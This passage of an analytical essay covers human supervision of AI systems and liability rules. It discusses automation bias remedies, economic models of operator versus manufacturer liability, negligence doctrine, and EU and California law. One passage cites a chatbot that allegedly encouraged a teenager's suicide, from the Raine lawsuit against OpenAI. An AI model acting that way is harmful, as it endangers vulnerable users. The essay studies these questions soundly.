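Supervisors can record their own judgment before they see the system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Htin suggests that a judge could enter reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, and that the system could then prompt the judge to reconcile any difference. However, this takes time. In Wang and colleagues' study, clinicians took 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI and 14.0 without it, and a doctor who reads every scan first would lose most of that saving. Recording a judgment first also helps little where the system detects patterns that no doctor can see.

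Another option is to hide the outputs that are most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI scores in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. Using a simulation that replaced clinicians' assisted answers with their unassisted ones, they estimated that hiding the diagnoses in this range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. In practice, clinicians might trust the remaining outputs more. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, use a separate model to decide which predictions to withhold.

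Explanations and warnings don't always stop people from relying too much on AI systems. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the output easier than doing the task alone, but explanations can also increase over-reliance. For example, an outline around a suspected tumour shows a doctor where to check, but a scan marked "clear" gives her no sign of where the system failed to look. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Letting people see a system fail may work better. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen failures during training relied on the system less afterwards.

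Adding a second supervisor may help less than expected. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Having two people check separately, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, should help more than having them check together, but both may still defer to the same output.

Workload limits give people time to check an AI system's output. A doctor with six hours to read scans can spend three minutes on each of 120 scans, but only 1.8 minutes on each if the hospital sends her 200. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% when the chatbot was available. But people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often with the limit as without it. More time therefore seems to improve people's thinking in general without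 reducing automation bias.

Attention monitoring mainly targets lapses. A camera could have detected that the Uber driver was looking away from the road, but it can't tell whether a doctor looking at a scan is thinking about it. Records of what people open are slightly better evidence of thought. In the hiring experiment, people who opened more pages of detailed information tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. But if an employer set targets for pages opened, staff could meet them by clicking without reading.

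Planted test cases measure directly whether a supervisor catches errors. The hospital adds scans with known wrong outputs to the doctor's normal work, and removes them before they can affect a patient. If she reads 50 scans a day and the system gets one in 1,000 wrong, she sees a real error about once every 20 working days. One planted error a day adds 20 in the same period. Seeing errors more often may also help her notice them, and Kupfer and colleagues suggest showing people the ones they miss. The results could also serve as evidence in court.

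Planted errors need careful design, because they can be easier to spot than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that they can overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Using only a few planted errors also gives an imprecise estimate. A doctor who catches 12 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. The hospital would need to combine results from several doctors or several months before deciding whether its supervision works. It should also plant correct outputs that look surprising, so that doctors cannot score well by rejecting everything unusual.

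## Which liability rule gives each party a reason to supervise?

Planted test cases and longer reading times cost money, and a hospital is more likely to pay for them if missed tumours cost it money too. A manufacturer is likewise more likely to pay for making the system more accurate if it has to pay for misses. But a patient normally recovers a loss only once. If a patient wins €100,000 and the hospital pays all of it, the miss costs the manufacturer nothing. If the manufacturer pays all of it, the hospital can save money by checking less while the manufacturer pays for the misses. If each pays half, preventing the miss saves each of them only €50,000.

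A court could avoid this conflict if it could see what both parties had done, because it could then hold liable whichever had done too little. But much of a manufacturer's work on accuracy is a trade secret, and nobody can see how hard a doctor thought about a scan. Several economists have therefore used mathematical models to work out how people would behave under different rules. The numbers in their papers are illustrative, and the results depend on people behaving as the models assume.

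### An expert who can check the output

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies an expert whose AI system sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it produces a plausible but unfounded output. Its examples are doctors, lawyers, engineers and architects, but the reasoning can also apply to the tumour system. Suppose the expert is a self-employed doctor, who is both user and operator. Her patient has a shadow on his lung, and she must either order a biopsy, which is the safe choice, or send him home, which saves the cost of the biopsy but harms him if he has a tumour.

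The system's reliability, ρ, is the probability that its output rests on sound information. A reliable output is always right, and an unreliable one is a guess, which is right half the time. The chance that an output is right is therefore ρ + (1 − ρ)/2, or (1 + ρ)/2. If ρ is 0.8, the output is right 90% of the time.

How far the doctor should trust the output "clear" also depends on q, the chance of a tumour before she consulted the system. After a "clear", the chance that the patient is healthy is

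(1 + ρ)(1 − q) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q].

If q is 30% and ρ is 0.8, this comes to 1.26/1.32, or about 95%. One in 22 patients with a "clear" result still has a tumour.

The doctor can check the output at a cost of k. A check exposes a guess with probability m and never raises a false alarm. If it exposes a guess, she ignores the output and her estimate of the chance of a tumour returns to 30%. De Chiara and colleagues give example values, which can be read in thousands of euros. Sending the patient home saves €4,000. A missed tumour costs the patient €20,000, and it costs the doctor €4,000 in lost reputation and distress. A check costs €200 (k) and exposes 80% of guesses (m).

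With a reliability of ρ = 0.8, about 15% of "clear" outputs are guesses. Exposing one saves €3,200 on average, because sending home a patient with a 30% chance of a tumour saves €4,000 but has an expected cost of 0.3 × €24,000 = €7,200. The check is worth about 0.15 × 0.8 × €3,200, or nearly €390, which is almost twice what it costs. At ρ = 0.9 it would be worth only €188, less than it costs, so the doctor should stop checking. The check breaks even at a reliability of about 89%.

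### What each party does when the other pays

If the operator is liable, the doctor faces exactly these amounts, because she pays the patient's €20,000 and bears her own €4,000. She therefore keeps checking as long as it is worth the cost.

If the manufacturer is liable, a missed tumour costs her only the €4,000. Even if she learned that the output was a guess, she would still send the patient home, because she would expect to lose 0.3 × €4,000 = €1,200 by doing so and to save €4,000. A check could not change her decision, so she never pays for one.

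The manufacturer has the opposite incentives. Customers can't see how much it invests in accuracy, so it can't charge more for investing more. Under operator liability it therefore invests nothing, and the system stays at the baseline reliability that freely available technology provides. Under manufacturer liability, each additional percentage point of reliability saves the manufacturer €30 per patient in expected damages, so it invests until another point would cost more than that. But if the doctor checks the outputs for a reason other than liability, the same point saves the manufacturer only €6, because her checks already catch most errors. Better supervision can therefore lead to a less accurate system. With no liability, the doctor doesn't check and the manufacturer doesn't invest.

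The better rule depends on the baseline. When the system is often wrong, checking prevents a lot of harm, and operator liability can be better. When it is rarely wrong, checking adds little, and manufacturer liability is better because it at least gives the manufacturer a reason to keep improving the system. With the example values, the better rule changes at a baseline of about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology advances. A legislature would then have to change the law at the right moment for each kind of system, which would be difficult because the figures it needs mostly belong to the manufacturers.

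Better technology can also lead the doctor to stop checking too early. Suppose a missed tumour costs her €20,000 in reputation and distress, rather than €4,000. She then has a reason to check even when the manufacturer is liable, but only until the system's reliability reaches 83%. Checks are worth their cost up to 96%, but she ignores the patient's loss because someone else pays for it. If new technology raises reliability from just under 83% to just over it, she stops checking and more tumours go undetected. The manufacturer then has more reason to invest, but this may not make up for the lost checks.

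This reasoning assumes that customers cannot see how accurate the system is. If they could, operator liability would be enough. The doctor would pay more for a system that reduced her damages, and the manufacturer could recover its investment through the price. Published results from independent tests could therefore partly replace manufacturer liability, though a test before sale gives little information about later drift. A manufacturer can also accept liability voluntarily to show that it intends to invest. De Chiara and colleagues read Microsoft's 2023 promise this way. Microsoft undertook to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material generated by its AI software, which gives it a reason to prevent infringements.

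In the model, manufacturer liability is always better for low-risk tasks, because the doctor never checks a "clear", whoever is liable. With the example values, a task is low-risk if the chance of a tumour is below one in six. The doctor would then send the patient home even without the system, so learning that a "clear" was a guess would not change her decision. Many screening programmes would count as low-risk, since few of the people they screen have a tumour. But in the model a check can only reveal that the output was a guess. In practice, a doctor who looks at the scan again may also find the tumour itself, so checks are worth more than in the model, especially in screening.

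### Liability for operators who did not check

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, which comes closest to a legal duty to supervise. The doctor pays for the missed tumour if she did not check the output, and the manufacturer pays if she did. This gives the doctor a strong reason to check. The manufacturer still has some reason to invest, because it pays for the errors that her checks fail to catch.

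The table applies the model's formulas to the example values and shows the net benefit of using the system for one patient, after subtracting the harm, the checking and the manufacturer's investment. It assumes the doctor can prove what her check found.

| Baseline reliability | Operator pays | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays unless she checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €1,120 | €990 | €1,190 |
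| 80% | €2,040 | €2,190 | €2,100 |
| 90% | €2,360 | €2,600 | €2,400 |

The conditional rule is the best of the three for the least reliable system, because it preserves the checks and adds a little investment. In the other two rows it beats operator liability, but not manufacturer liability, because a manufacturer whose customers check everything has much less to gain from improving the system.

It also causes too much checking. The doctor checks partly to protect the patient and partly to pass a possible €20,000 bill to someone else. With the example values, she keeps checking until reliability reaches about 93%, although the checks stop being worth their cost at 89%. A lawmaker might accept the extra checks for the sake of safety, but they take time the doctor could have spent on other patients.

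The rule works much worse if the doctor can prove that she checked but nobody can prove what she found. She can then discover that the output is a guess, send the patient home anyway, and leave the manufacturer to pay. She does so because she has only €4,000 of her own at stake. She checks whenever reliability is below 95%, and each check wastes €200 because it doesn't affect her decision. A hospital's rule that doctors must tick "I have reviewed this output" could easily have this effect.

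The doctor's own loss in the model includes how much she cares about the patient, so her conscience can partly replace proof. If she valued the distress and damage to her reputation from a missed tumour at more than about €13,300, she would order the biopsy whenever she exposed a guess, and proof that she had checked would be enough. A loss that large is plausible for many doctors, but less plausible for a company that sorts thousands of job applications and never meets the people it rejects.

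At very high reliability, the conditional rule fails for a different reason, and plain manufacturer liability is better. Errors become so rare that the doctor would rather risk paying damages than spend €200 on every check. Since she doesn't check, she is liable and the manufacturer is not, so the manufacturer has no reason to improve the system further.

When doctors can prove that they checked, there is little reason to choose plain operator liability over the conditional rule. Operator liability can be strictly better than both alternatives only if checking is worthwhile, the baseline is neither very low nor very high, the operator has little of her own at stake, and nobody can prove what the check found. De Chiara and colleagues add that some of these conditions may not be hard to meet, and that the litigation needed to apply the conditional rule could be unreasonably expensive.

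### Users who overestimate the system

The doctor in that model is assumed to calculate probabilities correctly, but the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that assumption. In their 2025 paper on advisory algorithms, Obidzinski and Oytana model a user who may overestimate the system's accuracy. In their model, the manufacturer chooses the accuracy and the price, and the user decides whether to buy the system and how much effort to put into her own judgment. The law divides liability between them in fixed shares.

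Without any bias, making the user fully liable gives both parties the right incentives. Because she bears all the harm, she puts in the right amount of effort and will pay more for a more accurate system. If an improvement saves her €1,000 a year in expected damages, the manufacturer can charge €1,000 a year more for it, and will make the improvement if it costs less than that. Operator liability has the opposite result when accuracy is hidden, but here the user knows how accurate the system is and can pay accordingly.

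Suppose the system is right 90% of the time but the user believes it is right 95% of the time. She expects half as many errors as there are, so she thinks her own effort is half as useful as it is and puts in too little. How much the manufacturer invests in accuracy depends on how well she perceives improvements. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% and she thinks it has risen from 95% to 97%, she will pay for only half of the improvement, and the manufacturer will invest too little. If she overestimates improvements, the manufacturer will invest too much.

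If the manufacturer bears a share of the liability, it pays for some of the errors that occur, so its spending on accuracy depends less on how accurate users believe the system is. But users then have less to lose, and they were already making too little effort. Whether sharing liability helps depends on which effect is larger. The case for sharing is clearest when users overestimate improvements in accuracy, which leads the manufacturer to spend too much on them. Bearing some of the liability makes it spend less, and users may think harder because the system is less accurate. When users underestimate improvements, the result is uncertain. More liability gives the manufacturer a reason to raise accuracy, but a more accurate system makes users less careful, and the manufacturer would pay part of the cost of their carelessness.

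The paper therefore shows that shared liability can be better than full user liability, but not that it always is, and it doesn't recommend particular shares. It also suggests that a small overestimate of a system's accuracy weakens supervision more when the system is very good. If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who overestimates its accuracy by half a percentage point expects an error rate of 9.5% instead of 10%. If it is right 99% of the time, the same overestimate makes her expect 0.5% instead of 1%, which is half the actual number of errors.

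Obidzinski and Oytana consider two other remedies. One is a negligence rule, under which the manufacturer pays if the system falls below a minimum accuracy and the user pays otherwise. Courts would struggle to set the right minimum, and a minimum would not stop a manufacturer from investing too much. The other remedy is to correct the user's beliefs. A monopolist has no reason to tell its customers that its product is worse than they think, but a competitor might.

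The model is less directly about supervision than it looks. The user makes an effort to learn something the system cannot determine, such as whether a patient would benefit from an operation if he does have cancer. She doesn't learn whether the system is wrong. If the patient wouldn't benefit, she cancels the operation, which also protects him if the diagnosis was wrong. A doctor who rereads a scan is checking the diagnosis itself, so the paper's results may not fully apply to her.

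### Users who overlook their own lapses

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) examines systems that act by themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, such as a car that sometimes hands control back to the driver. The more autonomous the system, the less often the user has to intervene, but the less attentive she is when she does. "Sophisticated" users know they become less attentive, while "naive" users don't and expect their interventions to do no harm.

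The paper opens with a numerical example. Each intervention costs the user 40 in effort, in addition to any harm that follows from it.

| Autonomy | Chance of having to intervene | Expected harm per intervention | Development cost | Social cost | Manufacturer's profit if users are liable | Manufacturer's profit if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 | 11 | −1 |
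| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 | 7 | 1 |

The social cost is the development cost plus the expected cost of interventions. For low autonomy it is 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41. High autonomy has the lowest social cost, at 39.

To sell to everybody, the manufacturer sets a price that naive users will pay. These users count only the effort they save, so they will pay 0.4 × 40 = 16 for low autonomy and 0.8 × 40 = 32 for high autonomy. If users are liable for the harm, the manufacturer earns 16 − 5 = 11 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 = 7 from high autonomy, so it chooses low autonomy. If the manufacturer is liable, it also pays expected damages of 12 for low autonomy and 6 for high autonomy. Its profit is then −1 from low autonomy and 1 from high autonomy, so it chooses high autonomy, which is better for society.

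Unfortunately, the manufacturer can also change its price. Sophisticated users will pay 42 for a highly autonomous system when the manufacturer covers the harm, because they save 32 in effort and avoid the harm of 10 that they would cause without the system. If three quarters of users are sophisticated, selling only to them earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2, compared with 1 from selling to everyone. The naive quarter then go without a system that would have benefited them.

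The example ends there, but the manufacturer could earn even more by selling the low-autonomy system to sophisticated users for 26, which yields a profit of 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5. The social cost would then be 44.5, which is worse than the 41 when users are liable. (The profit of 11 given for when users are liable is also slightly too high. Sophisticated users who bear the harm would pay only 14 for low autonomy, so selling to everyone earns 9, which still beats 7.) In this example, making the manufacturer liable doesn't produce the more autonomous system once the manufacturer chooses the design and the price together.

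This strengthens the paper's general warning that manufacturer liability can encourage investment in autonomy but can also raise prices and slow the spread of a system that reduces harm. In extreme cases, the manufacturer might not develop the system at all. In another version of the model, all users are sophisticated and can choose how attentive to be. Full user liability is then best, because users are attentive and the price they are willing to pay already reflects the harm. The case for manufacturer liability therefore depends on there being users who don't know their own limits.

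### Residual liability

Both of those papers assume that courts cannot tell how much effort a user made. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, assume instead that courts can recognise negligent operators and victims, and propose that anyone who was negligent pays first. If nobody was negligent, the manufacturer has residual liability and pays for the harm, even if its product had no defect.

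| | Victim was careful | Victim was negligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator was careful** | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| **Operator was negligent** | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

The rule covers harm from a robot's decisions when a person still has some control over the robot. It would apply if a surgical robot mistook healthy tissue for a tumour and removed it, but not if a self-driving car's brakes failed. The operator could be negligent by using the robot on the wrong patient, skipping maintenance or ignoring its alerts.

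An operator who takes due care pays nothing for accidents, and one who doesn't may pay for all of them. If due care costs a hospital €100,000 a year and carelessness would cost it €400,000 a year in damages, the hospital will be careful. If patients are careful too, the manufacturer pays for the accidents that remain, so it has a reason to invest in research until another euro would prevent less than a euro of harm. The court has to judge only the care that the operator and the victim took, which is usually easier than deciding how much research would have been enough.

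The buyer doesn't need to understand how safe the robot is. Imagine two robots that do the same job. One costs €50,000 to produce and causes €20,000 in expected damages, and the other costs €55,000 and causes €5,000. In a competitive market they would sell for about €70,000 and €60,000, because the prices include the expected damages. A hospital that only compares prices will buy the safer one.

Since careful operators never pay for accidents under this rule, they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could charge for each use. If a careful hospital's scans still cause €3 of damage each on average, a fee of €3 per scan makes the hospital consider that cost before it scans another patient. Safer robots would have lower fees, so the manufacturer would still have a reason to improve them. It would also have a reason to update old robots, or to lease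 robots instead of selling them so that it could replace dangerous ones. This would not help much with robots whose manufacturer had gone out of business, for which the paper suggests safety inspections.

The manufacturer also has a reason to record how operators behave, because it escapes liability if it can prove that the operator was negligent. Parisi, in *Liability or no liability?*, extends the idea to third parties in general, who would have a reason to monitor how careful everyone else was. Patients have a reason to sue because they receive the damages. Victims would have no such incentive under a rival proposal by the economist Steven Shavell, in which damages for accidents with automated vehicles would go to the state.

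Under both residual liability and the conditional rule, an operator who did her part can leave the loss with the manufacturer. But the conditional rule requires a check every time, while a negligence standard need only require the checks that are worth making. In the earlier example with a baseline of 90%, the check cost €200 and was worth €188, so a court using the Learned Hand test would not find the doctor negligent for skipping it. The manufacturer would remain liable and keep investing, and the net benefit would be about €2,600 instead of €2,400. This advantage depends on the court being able to work out what a check was worth.

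In Europe today, a patient usually bears the loss if the hospital was careful and the patient cannot prove a defect. Residual liability would move that loss to the manufacturer. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could observe such a rule in practice when they wrote, so they could only conjecture about how it would work.

### When the assumptions fail

The models recommend different rules mainly because they make different assumptions about what courts can verify, what users know and who can pay.

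| Model | Can a court verify the user's care? | What do users know? | Who must be able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | Needed only for the conditional rule | The odds, but not what the manufacturer invests | Both parties |
| Obidzinski and Oytana on advisory algorithms | No | The system's accuracy, though they may overestimate it | Both parties |
| Obidzinski and Oytana on inattention | No | The system's autonomy, though some overlook their own lapses | Both parties |
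| Guerra and colleagues | Yes | They need not know how safe the robot is | Mainly the manufacturer |

If a court cannot verify whether anyone checked, the conditional and residual rules both make one party always pay, and the burden of proof determines which. If the doctor has to prove that she checked and can't, she always pays, as under operator liability. She then has a reason to check, but the manufacturer may have no reason to invest. If the manufacturer has to prove that she was negligent and can't, it always pays, and she has little reason to check. A legislature that wants both parties to take care therefore has to decide what records they must keep, as well as who is liable.

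The main advantage of full user liability is that users reward the manufacturer for real improvements. That advantage is lost if users misjudge the system or themselves, or if they cannot observe how accurate the system is. The case for giving the manufacturer some liability therefore holds under several different assumptions, although the right amount depends on which ones apply. The case is strongest for very reliable systems, where checking adds least and a small overestimate distorts users' judgment most.

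Residual liability works well when buyers know little about a robot's safety, but less well against automation bias. The threat of paying for carelessness works best on people who can tell when they are being careless, but the clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan experiment all denied that the AI had misled them. The threat may work better on their hospital, which can measure how many errors they catch. None of the models separates the hospital from the doctor, although in practice the hospital pays and the doctor reads the scan.

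Full operator liability is the first rule to fail if the operator is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages. Under Hay and Spier's earlier model, which all of these papers cite, the manufacturer pays whatever the user cannot. Guerra and colleagues argue that their rule works regardless of the operator's wealth. That seems too optimistic, because a negligence claim doesn't deter an operator with nothing to lose. Their rule also relies heavily on the manufacturer, which may be a small company with one product and little insurance.

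## How can a failure to supervise be proved?

Any rule that makes liability depend on whether someone checked a system requires evidence of the check. In the hospital example, the patient's file contains the system's output, "clear", and the doctor's signature two minutes later. The file would look the same whether she spent those two minutes studying the scan or answered an email and then clicked "agree". The hospital can also point out that the system misses 2% of tumours, so it was bound to miss some patients' tumours.

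A missed error is itself evidence of carelessness, and the evidence is stronger when the error was easy to see. Suppose the doctor reads carefully nine times in ten and otherwise signs without looking. If careful reading catches 90% of the system's errors, then out of 100 errors she misses nine despite reading carefully and ten because she didn't look. A miss is then slightly more likely than not to result from carelessness. If the errors are so subtle that careful reading catches only 30%, she misses 63 despite reading carefully and the same ten because she didn't look, so a miss is only weak evidence against her.

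### Why negligence law may excuse users

The legal scholar Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from the principle that people are negligent only if more care would have prevented the harm. People can check AI systems that replicate human abilities. If a self-driving car's software overlooks a bus, anyone watching can see the error. But other systems are meant to find patterns that people cannot, and a doctor who receives a recommendation based on such a pattern has no principled reason to reject it. She may not discover that a diagnosis was wrong until the patient comes to harm. She may never find out whether a personalised treatment was wrong, because nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different one.

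When no human could detect an AI system's errors, a court can judge only the decision to use the system. If that decision was reasonable, Selbst argues, the court cannot later blame the user for missing the errors, because such a standard "turns negligence into strict liability." AI could therefore reduce the number of injuries but leave the people it still injures without a claim.

Selbst allows for exceptions, since users remain responsible for obviously wrong outputs and some systems show users what a prediction is based on. Caruana and colleagues built a model of pneumonia risk that doctors could inspect, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because they had been treated sooner. A doctor who could see this and still followed the rating might be negligent. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors could not have told whether the link made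 sense.

Experience may also help. Staff at Duke's hospitals developed an intuition for a sepsis system by working with it, and courts can eventually expect such knowledge of every careful user. Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly without new legislation. Companies keep failures secret, the same product may behave differently at different sites, and the technology may change before courts have worked out what counts as careful use.

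His argument is weaker for the tumour system than for one that predicts sepsis from dozens of measurements, because the missed tumour was visible on the first scan. In Wang and colleagues' knee-scan experiment, wrong AI diagnoses misled clinicians who had read the same scans correctly on their own, so clinicians could catch such errors if a court required them to.

### Judging the decision to rely on a system

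Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that negligence requires only the general category of harm to be foreseeable. Everybody knows that the system will misread some scans and that patients may suffer as a result, even if nobody can predict which scans. A court can therefore ask whether relying on the system was reasonable, as it would with any other risk. That depends on whether the operator chose a suitable system, how closely people supervised it, and how far they could assess its reasoning. Where they couldn't assess it, the court should look more closely at the decision to use the system and to keep using it.

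Selbst and Herbosch disagree less than it seems. Selbst also thinks that misdiagnosis is a foreseeable category of harm, and he also ends up looking at the decision to use the system. If that decision was reasonable, the patient loses on either account. Herbosch mainly adds the point about continued use. When the hospital changed its scanner, it in effect decided to rely on the system under new conditions without checking. The patient would not have to prove what the doctor was thinking when she signed the report, but he would have to show that a careful hospital would have checked and that the check would have revealed the problem before his scan.

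### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), courts can infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a version for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. If a model clearly malfunctions, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

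Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions. The claimant would still have to prove that the malfunction happened and that it caused the harm, but would not need an expert to explain what the developer should have done differently. Independent experts are hard to find, since many have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

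One objection is that claimants will uncover less about how companies behave if they can win without investigating. Ramakrishnan answers that they still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI rushed the model's release despite objections from safety staff.

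This proposal would do little for the patient with the missed tumour, because one wrong "clear" is not an obvious malfunction. The proposal also targets developers rather than the people who supervise their systems. However, similar reasoning could apply to supervisors when an error is very easy to see. If almost any doctor who looked at the scan would have noticed the tumour, the doctor who signed off on it most likely didn't look.

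### Automatic logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Herbosch thinks careful developers should keep accurate performance logs in any case, especially for systems that keep learning or receive updates. With such logs, a patient could find out which version read his scan and whether it was already doing worse on images from the new scanner.

Under Articles 19 and 26, manufacturers and operators must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. In the hospital example, a colleague found the tumour after eight months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence before the patient knew he had a claim. A court might decide that six months is too short for a system that looks for cancer, and laws on medical records may require longer storage. But a legislature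 that wants logs to serve as evidence should link the minimum period to the time people have to sue.

What a log contains matters as much as how long it is kept. The Act specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. The tumour system could therefore comply without recording how long the doctor had the scan open or whether she ever disagreed with an output.

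Even a detailed log needs interpretation. A doctor who closed a scan after one second almost certainly didn't study it, but ten seconds is harder to judge, since the clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study averaged less than that with the AI and were usually right. The patient would have to show how long it takes to read such a scan carefully, and that a careful reading would probably have revealed his tumour.

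### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets claimants ask a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The patient might do this with another doctor's reading of the first scan and the date on which the hospital changed its scanner. The manufacturer might then have to hand over the earlier complaint from the other hospital, which the patient had no way of knowing about.

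Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must consider trade secrets. They can order measures to keep a secret confidential while the parties use it in the case. Selbst describes some American criminal cases in which judges denied defendants any access to secret software instead of letting them see it under a protective order. European courts can also require a party to present its evidence in an understandable form, so a manufacturer that sends the patient a million lines of raw data may not have complied.

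The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The table shows when a court must presume one of these.

| What the claimant can show | What the court presumes | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | Damage and causal link |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Damage and causal link |
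| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | Defect | Nothing further about the defect, but the damage and its cause are part of what the claimant has to show |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Damage, and whatever the court has not presumed |

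The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules could link product liability to supervision. Once the AI Act's requirements apply to medical devices, a patient could try to show that the manufacturer failed to build in the means of human oversight required by Article 14. If the court accepts that this requirement is meant to prevent such injuries, it must presume that the system was defective. The patient would still need to link the missing feature to his missed tumour.

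None of this helps much against a hospital that has not modified the system, because the directive covers defective products and not careless supervision.

The European Union had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, with common rules on disclosure and burden of proof for claims based on fault. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, show that it probably influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage. The operator of a high-risk system could have been at fault for failing to monitor the system as instructed or to suspend its use. If a defendant refused to disclose evidence about such a system, the court could also have presumed the fault itself.

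Even this law would probably not have helped the patient. According to the proposal's preamble, it did not need to cover cases where AI only advised a person who made the decision, because a court could trace the damage to that person. The presumption would have been more useful if the hospital had let the system send patients home by itself. Bauer sees no successor to the proposal, which was withdrawn in February 2025. Claims against careless operators therefore depend on each country's rules of evidence.

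### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law deals with a different obstacle, the argument that nobody is responsible because the AI acted by itself. The law was enacted on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it could cover the manufacturer, the hospital and the doctor. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

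Defendants keep every other defence and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The California Legislature (2025) clarified the bill's effect on such defences and evidence through amendments in September, shortly before passing it. A hospital that can no longer blame the system alone can still argue that no careful doctor would have noticed the error.

AB 316 therefore barely affects Selbst's argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that courts may struggle with foreseeability and blame when a system behaves unpredictably, yet the law still lets defendants use evidence about foreseeability. The claimant still has to prove negligence, or whatever else the claim requires. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right.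 The ban stops a company from blaming its product, and it may shorten some arguments in court. No published ruling appears to have applied it yet.

### Vague standards and specified duties

A duty to take "reasonable care" can fit almost any situation, including ones that lawmakers did not foresee. But the patient has to convince the court of what a reasonable hospital would have done, usually with expensive experts, and the hospital cannot be sure beforehand what the court will decide. A breach of a duty to "compare the system's results with confirmed diagnoses every 30 days" is much easier to prove or disprove. But 30 days may be too long for one system and needlessly short for another, and a hospital may do the comparison without acting on it.

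Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, proposes to combine the two through "predetermined levels of care" for AI-based robots, a term that in his usage includes software. He lists three duties:

- **Monitoring.** The system should have tools that give a warning when it behaves unexpectedly. Whoever receives the warning must inform potential victims.
- **Emergency brakes.** Designers should include a way to shut the system down or switch off its intelligent functions. Using it carelessly could itself be negligent.
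- **Support and patching.** Designers should use what they learn from monitoring to repair or recall their systems.

Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, a court would presume negligence if a designer, operator or user failed to meet a duty that applied to them. If they met the duty, product liability would no longer apply and the claimant would have to prove actual negligence. Rachum-Twaig expects this to be easier than it is today because the monitoring would produce evidence. He would use the scheme only where a system's unpredictable behaviour makes the ordinary rules unworkable.

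Under this scheme, the patient could first ask whether anything in the tumour system was designed to detect unfamiliar images. If not, the manufacturer would be presumed negligent. If there was a warning and the manufacturer ignored it, the patient would have good evidence of actual negligence. He would still have to show that the failure led to his injury.

The protection for manufacturers looks too generous, however. A manufacturer could install a poor monitoring tool, a stop button and an update service, and then escape product liability for a badly trained model. EU countries could not grant that exemption anyway, because the Product Liability Directive forbids them to give claimants less protection than it provides. They might be able to adopt the presumption of negligence on its own, for example in claims against hospitals. Specifying how well the monitoring has to work would also help.

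### Procedure and capability

Rachum-Twaig's three duties concern the system and the response to its faults, and none requires evidence that a person supervising the system would notice a wrong output. The hospital can prove that it followed a procedure by showing that it assigned a doctor, trained her and gave her authority to disagree, but proving her capability would require evidence that she was likely to catch the error. Proof that someone checked can even be counterproductive if nobody can prove what the check found, as explained in the discussion of conditional liability.

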